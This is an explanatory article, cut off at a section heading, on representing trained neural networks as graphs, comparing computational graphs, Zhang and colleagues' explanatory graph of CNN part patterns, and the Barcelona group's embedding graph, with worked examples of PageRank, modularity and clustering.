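# Graphs of the inside of a trained neural network: explanatory, embedding, relational and co-activation graphs compared

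## A neural network as a graph, and what its layered shape does to graph measures

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through many small arithmetic steps. Programmers choose how the steps are arranged, and a training procedure sets the numbers used in them, often millions or billions, by making small adjustments until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Nobody can simply read from the trained network why it gives a particular answer.

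The steps feed into one another in a fixed pattern, so a network is already a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, between some of them. Sociologists, biologists and the builders of search engines have developed many tools for large graphs, including methods that find clusters of nodes and methods that score each node's importance. Several research groups have tried to apply these tools to neural networks. Some of them first decided that the network's existing graph was the wrong shape and built another one from the same network, such as a graph of object parts or one that links units whose activity rises and falls together. Whether the original graph is the wrong shape depends on the tool, and most of the reasons can be seen in a network of seven units.

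### Units, weights and filters

A neural network is made of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights, which are then fixed, while the activations change with each input. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, the last gives the output, and the ones between are hidden layers. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the activations of all units in the previous layer.

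Networks for images often use convolutional layers instead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis* (Horta, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Dublin City University, describes how they work. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values in the patch underneath and adds up the results. These sums form a grid, which passes through the activation function and usually a pooling step that shrinks it. The resulting grid, called a feature map, records how strongly the filter responded at each place. A layer with *k* filters produces *k* feature maps, which the next layer takes as its input. Filters tend to respond to dots and lines near the input and to whole objects and complicated shapes near the output.

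It is convenient to count one filter as one unit, and nearly all work on graphs of image networks does something similar. But a feature map holds many numbers, so getting a single activation per filter means averaging or otherwise compressing them. The weights need compressing too. Two filters in successive layers are connected by a small grid of weights (nine, if the filters are three pixels by three), which must be collapsed into one number to give the edge a single weight. A usual way is to take the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which discards their signs. *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) applied this norm to blocks of trained weights.

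### The computational graph

The computational graph of a neural network has a node for every unit and an arrow for every weight, pointing from the earlier unit to the later one. The graph is *directed*, because its edges have a direction, and *acyclic*, because no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. It is *layered*, meaning that its nodes fall into ordered layers and its edges run only between adjacent ones. It is also *bipartite*, meaning that its nodes can be split into two sets with no edge inside either set. The odd-numbered layers form one set and the even-numbered layers form the other.

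A plain feed-forward network, whose layers follow one another in a row, has all four properties, but a graph can have some without the others. For example, an acyclic graph can contain a triangle if edge directions are ignored, while a layered graph cannot. Much of what follows depends on that difference.

You and colleagues list the shape of the computational graph among its limitations. The graph has to be directed and acyclic, it is bipartite "at the layer level" (between one layer and the next), and the network as a whole has a single input and a single output. They say this restricts the use of general graph tools. They add that brains exchange information in both directions, which a directed acyclic graph cannot represent. They wanted to know which architectures predict well, and they defined an undirected alternative, the relational graph, to avoid these constraints. Horta makes the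 stronger claim that the layered and acyclic topology "would prevent the discovery of meaningful insights". He gives this in his thesis as a reason why researchers seldom study computational graphs with graph theory, but does not test it at that point. Much of the claim can be checked by hand, because it concerns how certain measures behave on certain graphs.

### The measures

The *degree* of a node is its number of edges. In a weighted graph, degree corresponds to the node's *strength*, the sum of the weights on its edges.

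The *clustering coefficient* is the share of possible edges between a node's neighbours that actually exist, averaged over all nodes. Each edge between two neighbours forms a triangle with the node. The *average path length* is the mean number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes.

*Betweenness* is a measure of how often a node lies on the way between others. If $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from node $s$ to node $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ the number of those that pass through $v$, then

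$$B(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

*PageRank*, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page introduced in 1998 to rank web pages, scores a node by the scores of the nodes that point to it. Franceschet (2010), in *PageRank*, explains it through an imaginary surfer who follows links at random for ever: a page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. Two things break this picture. On a page without outgoing links, a dangling node, the surfer is stuck, and the standard repair is a jump to a page picked at random. The surfer can also fall into a group of pages that link only to each other. To prevent that, at every step the surfer follows a link only with probability $d$, the damping factor, and otherwise jumps anywhere. The usual value of $d$ is 0.85. For a graph with $N$ nodes, where $A_{ji}$ is the weight of the edge from $j$ to $i$ and $s_j$ the total weight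 of the edges that leave $j$, *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network analysis of AI agents on the platform Moltbook, gives the formula with both repairs in it:

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\left(\sum_{j:\,s_j>0} PR(j)\,\frac{A_{ji}}{s_j} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j:\,s_j=0} PR(j)\right).$$

*Modularity* is a score for a division of the graph into communities, groups of nodes with many edges inside and few between. It compares the edge weight inside the communities with the weight one would expect if edges fell at random while every node kept its degree. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, give a formula for undirected weighted graphs. If $k_i$ is the strength of node $i$ and $m$ the total weight of all edges, random placement would put an expected weight of $k_ik_j/2m$ between nodes $i$ and $j$. One subtracts this from the actual weight,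 $A_{ij}$, and adds up the differences over all pairs that share a community:

$$Q = \sum_{\substack{i,\,j\ \text{in the}\\ \text{same community}}} \frac{A_{ij} - k_ik_j/2m}{2m}.$$

The sum takes each pair in both orders and also pairs every node with itself. $Q$ lies between −1 and 1.

Finding the division with the highest $Q$ is computationally hard, so people use approximations. The best known is the Louvain algorithm, which comes from that same paper. Every node starts as its own community. The algorithm goes through the nodes repeatedly, moving each into whichever neighbouring community raises $Q$ most, if any does. When no single move helps, it merges each community into a single node, adds up the edge weights between communities, and starts over on the smaller graph. It stops when a whole pass changes nothing. The outcome can depend on the order of the nodes, and modularity in general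 tends to miss communities below a certain size. A retrospective on the method, also titled *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2023), notes that many people treat community detection as a synonym for maximising modularity, despite its limitations.

### Seven units and twelve edges

A fully connected network with two input units, three hidden units and two output units has 7 nodes and 2×3 + 3×2 = 12 edges.

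If we ignore the direction of the edges, each hidden unit has four neighbours, the two inputs and the two outputs, and no edges connect these to each other. Each input or output has the three hidden units as neighbours, and no edges connect those to each other either. The clustering coefficient is therefore 0. Of the 21 pairs of nodes, 12 are one step apart and 9 are two steps apart, so the average path length is (12 + 18)/21, or about 1.43.

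The clustering coefficient is 0 and the path length is 30/21 whether the network is randomly initialised or well trained. Deleting the weakest edges before measuring can increase the path length, but the clustering coefficient remains 0 because removing edges from a bipartite graph cannot create a triangle. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) and *Cycles and clustering in bipartite networks* both recommend counting squares instead of triangles, which helps with sparse bipartite graphs. But a fully connected network contains every possible square, so this measure is always at its maximum and gives no information about what the network has learned unless edges are pruned first.

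With the arrows restored, the graph can be divided into *strongly connected components*, the largest groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other along the arrows. The graph is acyclic, so no path leads back to an earlier node, and each of the seven nodes forms its own component. Searching for larger groups of this kind is therefore useless in any feed-forward network.

In PageRank, a surfer who starts at an input runs out of arrows after two steps. Without the repairs, the equations have no solution except zero for every node; the random jumps keep the walk going. With the repairs, $d = 0.85$ and all weights equal, each input scores 0.079, each hidden unit 0.123 and each output 0.236. Scores rise towards the outputs. If the arrows are reversed, they rise towards the inputs by exactly the same amount, which suggests that the pattern has little to do with importance. Citation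 networks show a related effect. According to *Network-based ranking in social systems* (2020), PageRank favours old papers if most links point to older papers and recent ones if most links point to recent papers. The paper suggests rescaling the scores so that their mean and spread no longer depend on age, whose natural counterpart in a neural network is the layer.

### What the weights can still change

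The total PageRank of each layer is the same for any choice of positive weights, because every unit that is not an output passes its whole score (times $d$) to the next layer, however unequally it divides it. In the example, the inputs hold about 16% of the total, the hidden units 37% and the outputs 47%. Changing the weights can only change how each layer's total is divided among its units. Comparing hidden units with each other can therefore be informative, but comparing a hidden unit with an output mostly reflects which layer each is in.

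Betweenness behaves similarly. If we measure path length by the number of edges and ignore direction, each hidden unit scores 2 and each input or output scores 0.75, whatever the weights. Scores differ within a layer only if we convert the weights into lengths, with stronger edges being shorter.

The complaint about the layered shape applies least to modularity. With all weights equal, no division of the seven units has a modularity above zero, so the wiring alone has no communities. (A community of $a$ hidden units and $b$ others contributes $-(4a-3b)^2/576$, which is never positive.) But suppose training has left six strong edges of weight 1 and six weak edges of weight 0.1. The strong edges join the first input and first output to two of the hidden units, and the second input and second output to the third hidden unit. Dividing the units into these two groups gives a modularity of about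 0.36. The graph is as layered and bipartite as before and its clustering coefficient is still 0, so a graph can have communities without having triangles. For example, in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019) looked for communities and central units in a graph that keeps the layers.

In deeper networks, the layered shape alone can produce positive modularity. If a network has four fully connected layers of the same width and all its weights are equal, putting the first two layers in one community and the last two in another gives a modularity of 1/6, although the network has learned nothing. *Block-corrected Modularity for Community Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem in citation networks, where the papers' dates impose a structure that an algorithm may mistake for genuine communities.

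Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, address this problem by changing what "at random" means. They replace the term $k_ik_j/2m$ with the number of links expected if every node keeps its incoming and outgoing degrees and the layers keep their order. For the four equal layers, this expected number is 1 for each pair of units in adjacent layers and 0 for all other pairs. These values match the actual network, so every division scores 0 and the spurious communities disappear. On the citation networks and other acyclic graphs they tested, however, the correction made little difference. Communities found with ordinary undirected modularity scored almost as well on the new measure as those found by maximising it directly. This suggests that ignoring the arrows does little harm when searching for communities, but the four-layer example shows that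 the ordinary score is not reliable evidence that communities exist.

So the strong claim that a layered, acyclic shape blocks useful analysis seems too broad. The shape makes clustering coefficients and strongly connected components useless, and it biases PageRank by a calculable amount. Community detection and rankings within a layer can still be useful.

The weights are arguably a better reason to object to the computational graph. Trained weights are both positive and negative, and Horta points out that neither Louvain nor PageRank was designed for negative ones. One can take absolute values, but that treats a unit that excites another the same as a unit that suppresses it. Also, in a ReLU network, one can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant added to its sum) by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's outputs. This does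 change the edge weights and therefore the modularity, so two networks that compute the same outputs can have graphs with different communities.

### Skip connections

Many modern networks have skip connections, also called residual connections, which carry an activation past one or more layers and add it back in later. The ResNet family of image networks, which You and colleagues used in their experiments, has many of them. Adding one to the small example, from the first input straight to the first output, keeps the graph directed and acyclic but creates three triangles, one through each hidden unit. The clustering coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.21, and the average path length falls to 29/21.

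This happens only if the skip passes an odd number of layers. A skip past two layers closes a loop of four edges, and a graph is still bipartite if all its loops have even length. ResNet-50 consists of blocks of three convolutions, so a skip around one of its blocks passes two intermediate layers and makes no triangle. Plain feed-forward networks are therefore bipartite, but whether other networks are depends on their skips. Even when there are triangles, the clustering coefficient does not measure what the network has learned, because the 0.21 comes from the designer's wiring and training cannot change it.

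### Wiring and correlated activity

Neuroscientists face a related difficulty, and the way they handle it inspired part of the work on artificial networks. They can draw a brain as a structural graph, whose edges are physical connections, or as a functional graph. As Horta describes it, a functional graph's nodes are neurons or brain regions, and its edges are statistical correlations between their activity over time, calculated from data such as functional magnetic resonance imaging. Neuroscientists use functional graphs when the physical connections are missing or explain little.

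The structural and functional graphs of one brain can differ. Two regions with no direct connection may be active together because a third region drives both, so the functional graph has an edge where the structural graph has none. Two regions may also be physically connected yet show little correlation during the recording.

The same is true of an artificial network. Suppose that two of the three hidden units in the small example have nearly identical incoming weights. A layered graph cannot have an arrow between them because they are in the same layer. But their activations will rise and fall together on almost any set of inputs, so a functional graph has an edge between them. If both also follow the first input closely, the three nodes form a triangle. Since a functional graph can have edges within a layer and between distant layers, its clustering coefficient can be nonzero. Multiplying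 a unit's incoming weights by ten doesn't change the functional graph, since a correlation does not depend on scale.

A graph of strong correlations will contain many triangles whatever system it comes from. If one unit's activation has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. A high clustering coefficient is therefore weaker evidence of organisation in such a graph than in a graph of friendships.

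For any graph of a neural network, it helps to ask what a node is, what an edge is, whether the graph depends on the trained weights, and whether it depends on data. In the computational graph, a node is a unit and an edge is a weight. The connections are fixed before training, training sets only the values on the edges, and drawing the graph afterward requires no further data. A functional graph may have the same nodes, but its edges depend on both the trained weights and the sample of inputs, so two people who examine the same network with different sets of photographs can get different graphs.

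## The explanatory graph: object parts found inside convolutional filters

One node per filter makes sense only if each filter responds to one kind of thing. In a late layer of a network trained on pictures of horses, the same filter may respond to both the head and the neck. Its feature map then has two peaks in different places, and averaging the map into a single activation blends them. An edge from that filter to another doesn't show whether the connection concerns heads or necks.

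In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) set out to separate the patterns mixed together in each filter of a convolutional neural network (CNN). They asked how many patterns a filter responds to, which patterns occur together when the network sees part of an object, and where those patterns lie relative to each other. Their *explanatory graph* has a node for each *part pattern*, an activation peak that recurs in one filter's feature map across images and keeps a stable position relative to peaks in other filters, so one filter has many nodes. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) kept the method and added comparisons. *Extracting an Explanatory Graph to Interpret a CNN* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is the journal version.

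Earlier methods of examining a filter tended not to show its full mixture of patterns. One popular method generates the image that activates a filter most strongly, which shows only one of the filter's patterns. Another labels each filter by its highest 0.5% of activations and ignores the weaker ones.

### Telling parts from noise

The method needs no labels for object parts. It assumes that if one filter has a peak at a horse's head, other filters will have peaks at nearby parts, such as an ear, and that the displacements between these peaks will stay about the same from picture to picture. The method keeps the peaks that hold a steady position relative to others and treats the rest, such as a peak at a fence post, as noise. It starts with the last convolutional layer and works back towards the input. Patterns in late layers cover large, distinctive parts, which help to identify the smaller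 and vaguer patterns in the layer below.

The method treats the activation at each location in a filter's feature map for one image as a count of "activation entities". A location with activation 3 holds three of them, and one with a negative or zero response holds none. The number of entities at location $x$ is $F(x) = \beta\max(f_x, 0)$, where $f_x$ is the normalised response there and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 1. This turns the feature map into a cloud of points, and the method finds parts by explaining where the points lie.

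A standard tool for this is a *mixture model*, which supposes that each point comes from one of several sources, each with its own preferred region. Here the sources are the filter's $N$ part patterns and one dummy source for noise. All of them are equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a point at position $\mathbf{p}$ in the image is

$$P(\mathbf{p}) = \frac{1}{N+1}\left(P(\mathbf{p}\mid V_{\text{none}}) + \sum_{V} P(\mathbf{p}\mid V)\right).$$

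The dummy source, $V_{\text{none}}$, has the same small density everywhere. The preferred region of a part pattern $V$ depends on the $M$ patterns in the layer above to which the graph links it. Let $\mu_V$ be the usual position of $V$, $\mu_{V'}$ the usual position of a linked upper pattern $V'$, and $\mathbf{p}_{V'}$ the position of $V'$ in the present image. If the two patterns keep their usual displacement, $V$ should lie at $\mu_V - \mu_{V'} + \mathbf{p}_{V'}$. The compatibility of $V$ with a point at $\mathbf{p}$ combines one Gaussian (bell curve) of this kind for each link:

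$$P(\mathbf{p}\mid V) = \gamma \prod_{V'} \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mathbf{p}\;\middle|\;\mu_V - \mu_{V'} + \mathbf{p}_{V'},\ \sigma_{V'}^2\right)^{1/M}.$$

The variance $\sigma_{V'}^2$ comes from the data, and $\gamma$ is a constant that makes the total probability roughly 1. The exponent $1/M$ turns the product into a geometric mean, so adding links does not make a pattern fussier about its position. Zhang and colleagues note that the whole product is proportional to a single Gaussian centred on

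$$\mu_V + \frac{\sum_{V'} (\mathbf{p}_{V'}-\mu_{V'})/\sigma_{V'}^2}{\sum_{V'} 1/\sigma_{V'}^2}.$$

The fraction is the average distance the upper patterns have moved from their usual places, with more weight on those that vary little. The method predicts that $V$ has moved by the same amount.

To locate $V$ in an image, the method picks the location in the filter's feature map with the highest score $F(x)\,P(\mathbf{p}_x\mid V)$. The score is high where the activation is strong and the position is plausible.

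### A filter with two peaks

Suppose a filter has two part patterns, a head that usually lies 40 pixels from the left edge of the picture and a neck that usually lies at 70. This example uses only horizontal positions. Both patterns are linked to two upper patterns, a face and a chest. In a new picture, the horse stands further right, with the face and chest both 20 pixels to the right of their usual places, so the method predicts the head at 60 and the neck at 90.

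The filter's feature map has peaks at 62 and 91, and a third at 10 caused by a fence post. With a standard deviation of 10 pixels and a noise density of 0.001 per pixel, the model assigns 96% of the peak at 62 to the head, 97% of the peak at 91 to the neck, and almost all of the peak at 10 to noise.

Without the links, the model would have to use the usual positions, 40 and 70. The peak at 62 is closer to 70, so the model would attribute 86% of it to the neck. The edges of the explanatory graph therefore help determine what the nodes respond to. Because the nodes and edges depend on each other, the algorithm has to learn them together, whereas in a computational graph one can define a unit without mentioning its neighbours.

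### Learning the graph

The learning procedure resembles expectation-maximisation, a standard method for mixture models that alternates between assigning points to sources and refitting the sources to their points. Each pattern starts at a random position. In each round, the algorithm computes how well every pattern accounts for the activation entities in all the training images, then moves each $\mu_V$ towards the entities that $V$ accounts for. It then greedily reselects each pattern's links, picking the $M$ patterns in the layer above that make the observed feature maps most probable. Zhang and colleagues used $M = 15$ links and 20 rounds. Once a layer is finished, its patterns' positions in every image serve as the fixed reference for the layer below.

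The top layer has nothing above it, so its patterns link only to a dummy node at a constant position. The formula then reduces to a Gaussian around $\mu_V$, a fixed position in the image. This works because the group cropped each image to the object using hand-drawn bounding boxes, so heads and tails already tended to be in similar places. A horse facing left and one facing right presumably need separate top-layer patterns for the head. The method uses no part annotations, but it does need boxes around whole objects.

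It also requires a separate network for each kind of object. For the image classifier VGG-16, the group started with a version trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and fine-tuned its convolutional layers to distinguish a single category, such as cats, from background. Each graph describes one of these fine-tuned networks.

VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, of which the graph covers the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth. Each has 512 filters. The group set the number of patterns per filter to 40 in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two, which gives

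$$512 \times (40 + 40 + 20 + 20) = 61{,}440$$

nodes. The 51,200 nodes below the top layer have 15 upward links each, or 768,000 edges in all, about 0.1% of the edges that could exist between neighbouring layers. For the residual networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, three layers with 128, 256 and 512 filters have 40, 20 and 10 patterns per filter, so every graph layer has 5,120 nodes and the whole graph 15,360.

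The survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes the graph as a compression of the feature maps, in which tens of thousands of nodes represent tens of millions of activations. The activation count matches all thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16. But the graph covers only four of those layers, which have about one million activations per image at the usual input size, so the ratio is closer to 16 activations per node.

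The node count does not measure how mixed the filters are. Zhang and colleagues began by asking how many patterns a filter responds to, but they set the number by hand, at 40 for every filter in one layer and 20 for every filter in another. The mixture model gives all of a filter's patterns the same prior probability, so it cannot reduce the weight of the ones it does not need. A filter that responds only to eyes still gets 40 nodes, some of which must be near-duplicates or fits to noise.

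### Whether a node keeps to one part

The experiments covered VGG-16, the two residual networks and the encoder of a VAE-GAN, an image-generating model whose encoder compresses pictures into a short code. They used 37 animal categories from three photo datasets with marked parts: one (birds) from CUB200-2011, six from the Pascal VOC Part dataset and thirty from a dataset based on the ILSVRC 2013 detection challenge.

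To inspect the patterns, Zhang and colleagues cut out the patches where each node scored highest. Patches from the same node tended to show the same part. They also kept only the activations belonging to the top-scoring 10% of patterns and had a second network reconstruct a picture from them. The reconstructions showed the animal but little of the background.

Human raters then judged the purity of nodes in the second graph layer, meaning how many of a node's top detections showed the same part. For each node, they looked at the highest-scoring detections that together made up 30% of its total score over all images. They judged raw filters the same way, once using the filter's whole feature map and once using only its highest peak, and found the nodes purer. Average purity was also computed for only the highest-scoring nodes, to match the number of filters. For VGG-16, this compared the top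 512 of 20,480 nodes with all 512 filters, which favors the nodes if higher-scoring nodes also tend to be purer.

The group's other measure of consistency, *location instability*, needs no raters. If a node always detects, say, a bird's shoulder, then its distance from the bird's head should not change much between pictures. For each picture one measures the distance from the node's detection to three marked landmarks, the head, back and tail, and divides it by the diagonal of the image. The instability of the node is the average of the three standard deviations:

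$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(d^{\text{head}})} + \sqrt{\operatorname{var}(d^{\text{back}})} + \sqrt{\operatorname{var}(d^{\text{tail}})}\right).$$

Zhang and colleagues computed this on the bird photographs for the 500 highest-scoring nodes and the 500 most active filters, using the 20 highest-scoring pictures for each.

| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
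| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

Two older methods for finding recurring image patterns scored 0.1341 and 0.2291. The improvement is large and holds for four quite different networks, so the nodes seem steadier than the filters they come from.

It is harder to say how much of this reflects the network's representation of parts, because the algorithm optimises for what is being measured. A node's score already includes how close the detection is to its expected position, so picking the 500 highest-scoring nodes favours those with stable positions. There are also far more nodes to pick from, 61,440 against 4,224 filters in the whole of VGG-16. Because the pictures are cropped, a detector that ignored the network and always pointed to the same spot in the crop would also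 have fairly low instability, as long as the birds' heads and tails did not move around much. Such a detector would be a useful control, but the baselines do not include one.

### Finding heads from three examples

The nodes have no names. To test whether they are useful outside the network, Zhang and colleagues named some of them and used those nodes to find animals' heads, with only three labelled heads per category.

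They did this with an *And-Or graph*, a hierarchy in which an OR node chooses one of its children and an AND node combines all of them. The top node is an OR node for the head, which chooses among three templates, one for each labelled example. Each template is an AND node. It collects the part patterns from the explanatory graph that score well near the labelled head and adds up their scores. Each part pattern is an OR node that chooses the best location in its filter's feature map. Fixed displacements from these locations then give the position of the head.

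Each template uses a surprisingly large number of patterns. For the birds and the ILSVRC animals it uses 10% of all nodes, which is 6,144 nodes in VGG-16, and for VOC Part it uses 40%, which is 24,576. Having thousands of detectors vote may be a good way to find a head, but nobody could read a list of those detectors as an explanation of how the network represents a head.

The main measure is the distance between the predicted and true positions, scaled for size, so lower is better. The table below compares the explanatory graph with an And-Or graph whose patterns the group had mined using the part labels, and with the best of the other methods.

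| Dataset | Explanatory graph | And-Or graph, patterns mined with part labels | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 | 0.0862 | 0.0915 | 0.2333 |
| VOC Part | 0.1765 | 0.1767 | 0.244 |
| ILSVRC animals | 0.1250 | 0.1344 | 0.184 |

The other methods included Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, which unsurprisingly did badly on the birds (0.4131 at best) because it had three labelled heads to learn from. Zhang and Zhu say the explanatory graph cut errors by about a third relative to the second-best method. Zhang's 2019 lecture slides, *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, give a range from one third to two thirds. Both figures seem to leave out the middle column, which shows the group's own earlier method. Compared with that method, the graph reduced errors by 6% on the birds, 7% on the ILSVRC animals and almost nothing on VOC Part.

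So most of the advantage over standard detectors probably comes from the And-Or graph and the use of patterns inside filters, which both methods share. The explanatory graph's own contribution is to find patterns before any parts are labeled, so that the same patterns could be used for heads, tails or legs. Matching a method that used the labels from the start is a respectable result, though a smaller one than the comparison with Fast R-CNN suggests.

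The extended paper also scores detections by overlap, counting one as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. The explanatory graph again has the best average, with 20.3% on VOC Part against 15.5% for the next method, and 39.1% against 31.9% on the ILSVRC animals. But some other method did better on three of the six VOC categories (cows, horses and sheep) and on 12 of the 30 ILSVRC categories. Zhang and colleagues call such cases "very few", which is not true on this measure, and attribute them to their method estimating only the centre of a part and not its size.

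### Textures and the group's later methods

Zhang and colleagues call the graph a "rough representation" of what the network has learned, and the extended paper adds that separating texture patterns from the filters remains difficult. This is because the method mainly assumes that a pattern keeps a fixed displacement from other parts of the object. Fur or feathers can activate a filter at many places, none of which keeps a fixed displacement from the head. The model can only assign these activations to the dummy source, along with those from fence posts, even though textures may matter a great deal for telling one animal from another.

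In his slides, Zhang says the key problem is to explain most of the information in a network, perhaps 70% to 90%. One could use the mixture model to estimate this share by adding up the activation entities assigned to the dummy source, but neither 2018 paper reports it.

The graph also covers only the convolutional layers and has no node for the answer "horse", so it cannot show which parts led to that answer. None of the experiments removes a part pattern from the network and checks whether the classification changes. The picture reconstructions come closest, but they run the remaining activations through a different network, not through the classifier. A node could therefore track a bird's shoulder very reliably even if the classifier does not use shoulders.

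Later work by the same group addressed some of these gaps, mostly by changing or adding networks. Zhang and Zhu describe *interpretable CNNs*, which add a training penalty to each filter. The penalty compares the filter's feature map with a set of templates, each showing the ideal activation for a part in one particular place. This pushes the filter to respond at a single location in pictures of one category and to stay inactive otherwise. If this succeeds, a filter is a reasonable node and doesn't need to be split into 40 patterns. But the result is a new network, which doesn't tell us much about the filters of the old one. A decision tree built on top of the interpretable filters estimates how much each one contributes to a prediction.

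Zhang's slides present another approach, an *explainer network* that learns to reproduce the feature maps of an existing network. It has an interpretable track, with filters for single parts, and a track with ordinary filters, and it mixes their outputs in proportions $p$ and $1-p$. Training raises $p$ as far as possible. Unlike the explanatory graph, this method measures how much of the original representation passes through the interpretable track. Other researchers later worked on the problem of units with mixed meanings in language models, training sparse autoencoders to split activations into simpler features.

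### The shape of the graph

The explanatory graph replaces filters with patterns that are closer to meaningful parts, but it has almost the same shape as the original network. Its edges join only patterns in neighbouring graph layers, so it is still layered and bipartite, and it is acyclic if all edges point upwards. Patterns from the same filter never share an edge, even if they represent the head and neck of one horse. The clustering coefficient is again 0. Zhang's slides use the term "cliques" for a node together with its several parents. In graph theory, a clique is a group in which every two nodes share an edge, and the largest one here has two nodes. For residual networks, the graph is even more strictly layered than the network because it has no counterpart to the skip connections.

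An edge in the explanatory graph represents a statistical regularity, a displacement between two patterns that stays stable over a set of images. It is not a weight, so two patterns can have an edge even if the lower filter has little influence on the upper one. The graph resembles a functional graph in this respect, except that the choice of photographs can change the nodes as well as the edges. Zhang and colleagues say one can regard the lower patterns as components of the higher ones, but the edges show only that the two move together.

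Horta judges that this graph does not suit graph algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues did not run any on it; they used it as a dictionary of detectors. Counting upward links cannot distinguish between nodes below the top layer, because the design gives each of them exactly 15. The number of links from below does vary, however. The position of a pattern with many such links, perhaps a head or a torso, helps to predict the positions of many smaller patterns.

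Even this number is only comparable within a layer. In the VGG-16 graph, the average node has 15 links from below in the second layer, 30 in the third and 15 in the fourth, because the number of patterns per filter drops from 40 to 20 between the second and third layers. In PageRank with upward arrows, all nodes in the bottom layer have the same score and divide it equally among 15 others, so the ranking within the second layer is the same as the ranking by links from below. The two rankings can differ only in the third and fourth layers.

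Communities might be more interesting. Patterns on a rigid part, such as the skull, keep steady displacements from each other, so they should share many links, while patterns on a freely swinging leg should form their own group. The analysis would have to account for the layers, as in the computational graph, because grouping the lower two layers of the VGG-16 graph into one community and the upper two into another gives a modularity of 0.08, whichever upper nodes the links lead to. A sensible comparison would be a shuffled graph in which each node keeps its 15 upward links but their targets are random.

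Learning the graph several times from different random starting positions would also be worthwhile. If dozens of upper patterns lie near the same ear, the greedy choice of 15 may be close to arbitrary, and a node with many links in one run could have few in the next. Standard algorithms also take one number per edge, but the important content of these edges is a displacement with a direction and a length. Ordinary community detection would discard the displacement and keep only whether two patterns are linked.

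## The embedding graph: images and filters in one network

Zhang and colleagues never ran a graph algorithm on the explanatory graph. Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017), at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, built a different graph for this purpose, the *embedding graph*. They wanted to run algorithms that follow paths between items, such as community detection, on what a trained network has already learned. The graph has nodes for both photographs and the network's units, so two photographs are close together if they activate the same units. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues presented it in a short workshop paper, *Building Graph Representations of Deep Vector Embeddings*, and called the experiments "highly exploratory".

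An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents an item such as a photograph. Classifiers usually work on the numbers in each vector, and clustering methods usually work on the distances between vectors. Neither follows a path from one photograph through two units to another photograph. The term "embedding graph" is easy to confuse with "graph embedding", which *Build2Vec* (2020), a study of data from buildings, describes as a way to convert graphs into vectors. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues instead convert vectors into a graph.

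### From activations to three values

The vectors come from the *full-network embedding*. Garcia-Gasulla, Moreno and colleagues developed it in *An Out-of-the-box Full-network Embedding for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) to classify images without training a new network. Most earlier methods fed a photograph to a pre-trained network and recorded the activations of one layer near the output. The full-network embedding records the activations of every convolutional and fully connected layer. It averages each filter's feature map into one number, which discards where in the image the filter responded. In VGG-16, the 4,224 filters and the 8,192 units of two fully connected layers give a vector of 12,416 numbers, each of which the group calls a feature.

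Activations in different layers have very different sizes, so the next step is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 2 then means that the feature is two standard deviations more active than its mean. The same picture of a bird therefore gets different values in a dataset of cars than in a dataset of other birds.

The last step replaces each standardised value with 1 (unusually high), −1 (unusually low) or 0 (typical). For classification, the group set the thresholds at 0.15 and −0.25, guided by an earlier study that had sorted features by whether their presence or absence characterised a class. On three datasets, the cut-offs that best separated these categories of features were 0.14 to 0.20 and −0.23 to −0.24.

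Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested these vectors on nine datasets with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Average accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher than with the better of two single-layer embeddings. The gain disappeared on the datasets of birds, pets and dogs, which overlap with the ImageNet pictures used to train VGG-16. Rounding to three values also helped. On a dataset of textures, accuracy was 72.3% with rounding and 68.6% with the standardised values unrounded.

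For the graph, the group moved the thresholds to 2 and −2 to get fewer edges. If the values followed a bell curve, the old thresholds would leave about 84% of them nonzero and the new ones under 5%. The good classification results came from the old thresholds, and the group did not report how well the sparser vectors classify.

The new lower threshold is also hard to reach for units with a ReLU, whose activation cannot fall below zero. The lowest standardised value such a unit can reach is minus its mean divided by its standard deviation. For a unit that is active in a share $p$ of the photographs, that ratio is at most $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the unit must be active in at least 80% of them before an activation of zero can count as −1. With the old threshold, 6% was enough. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that units near the output activate only sporadically. If they recorded activations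 after the ReLU, most of those units can never be assigned −1.

### Two nodes for every feature

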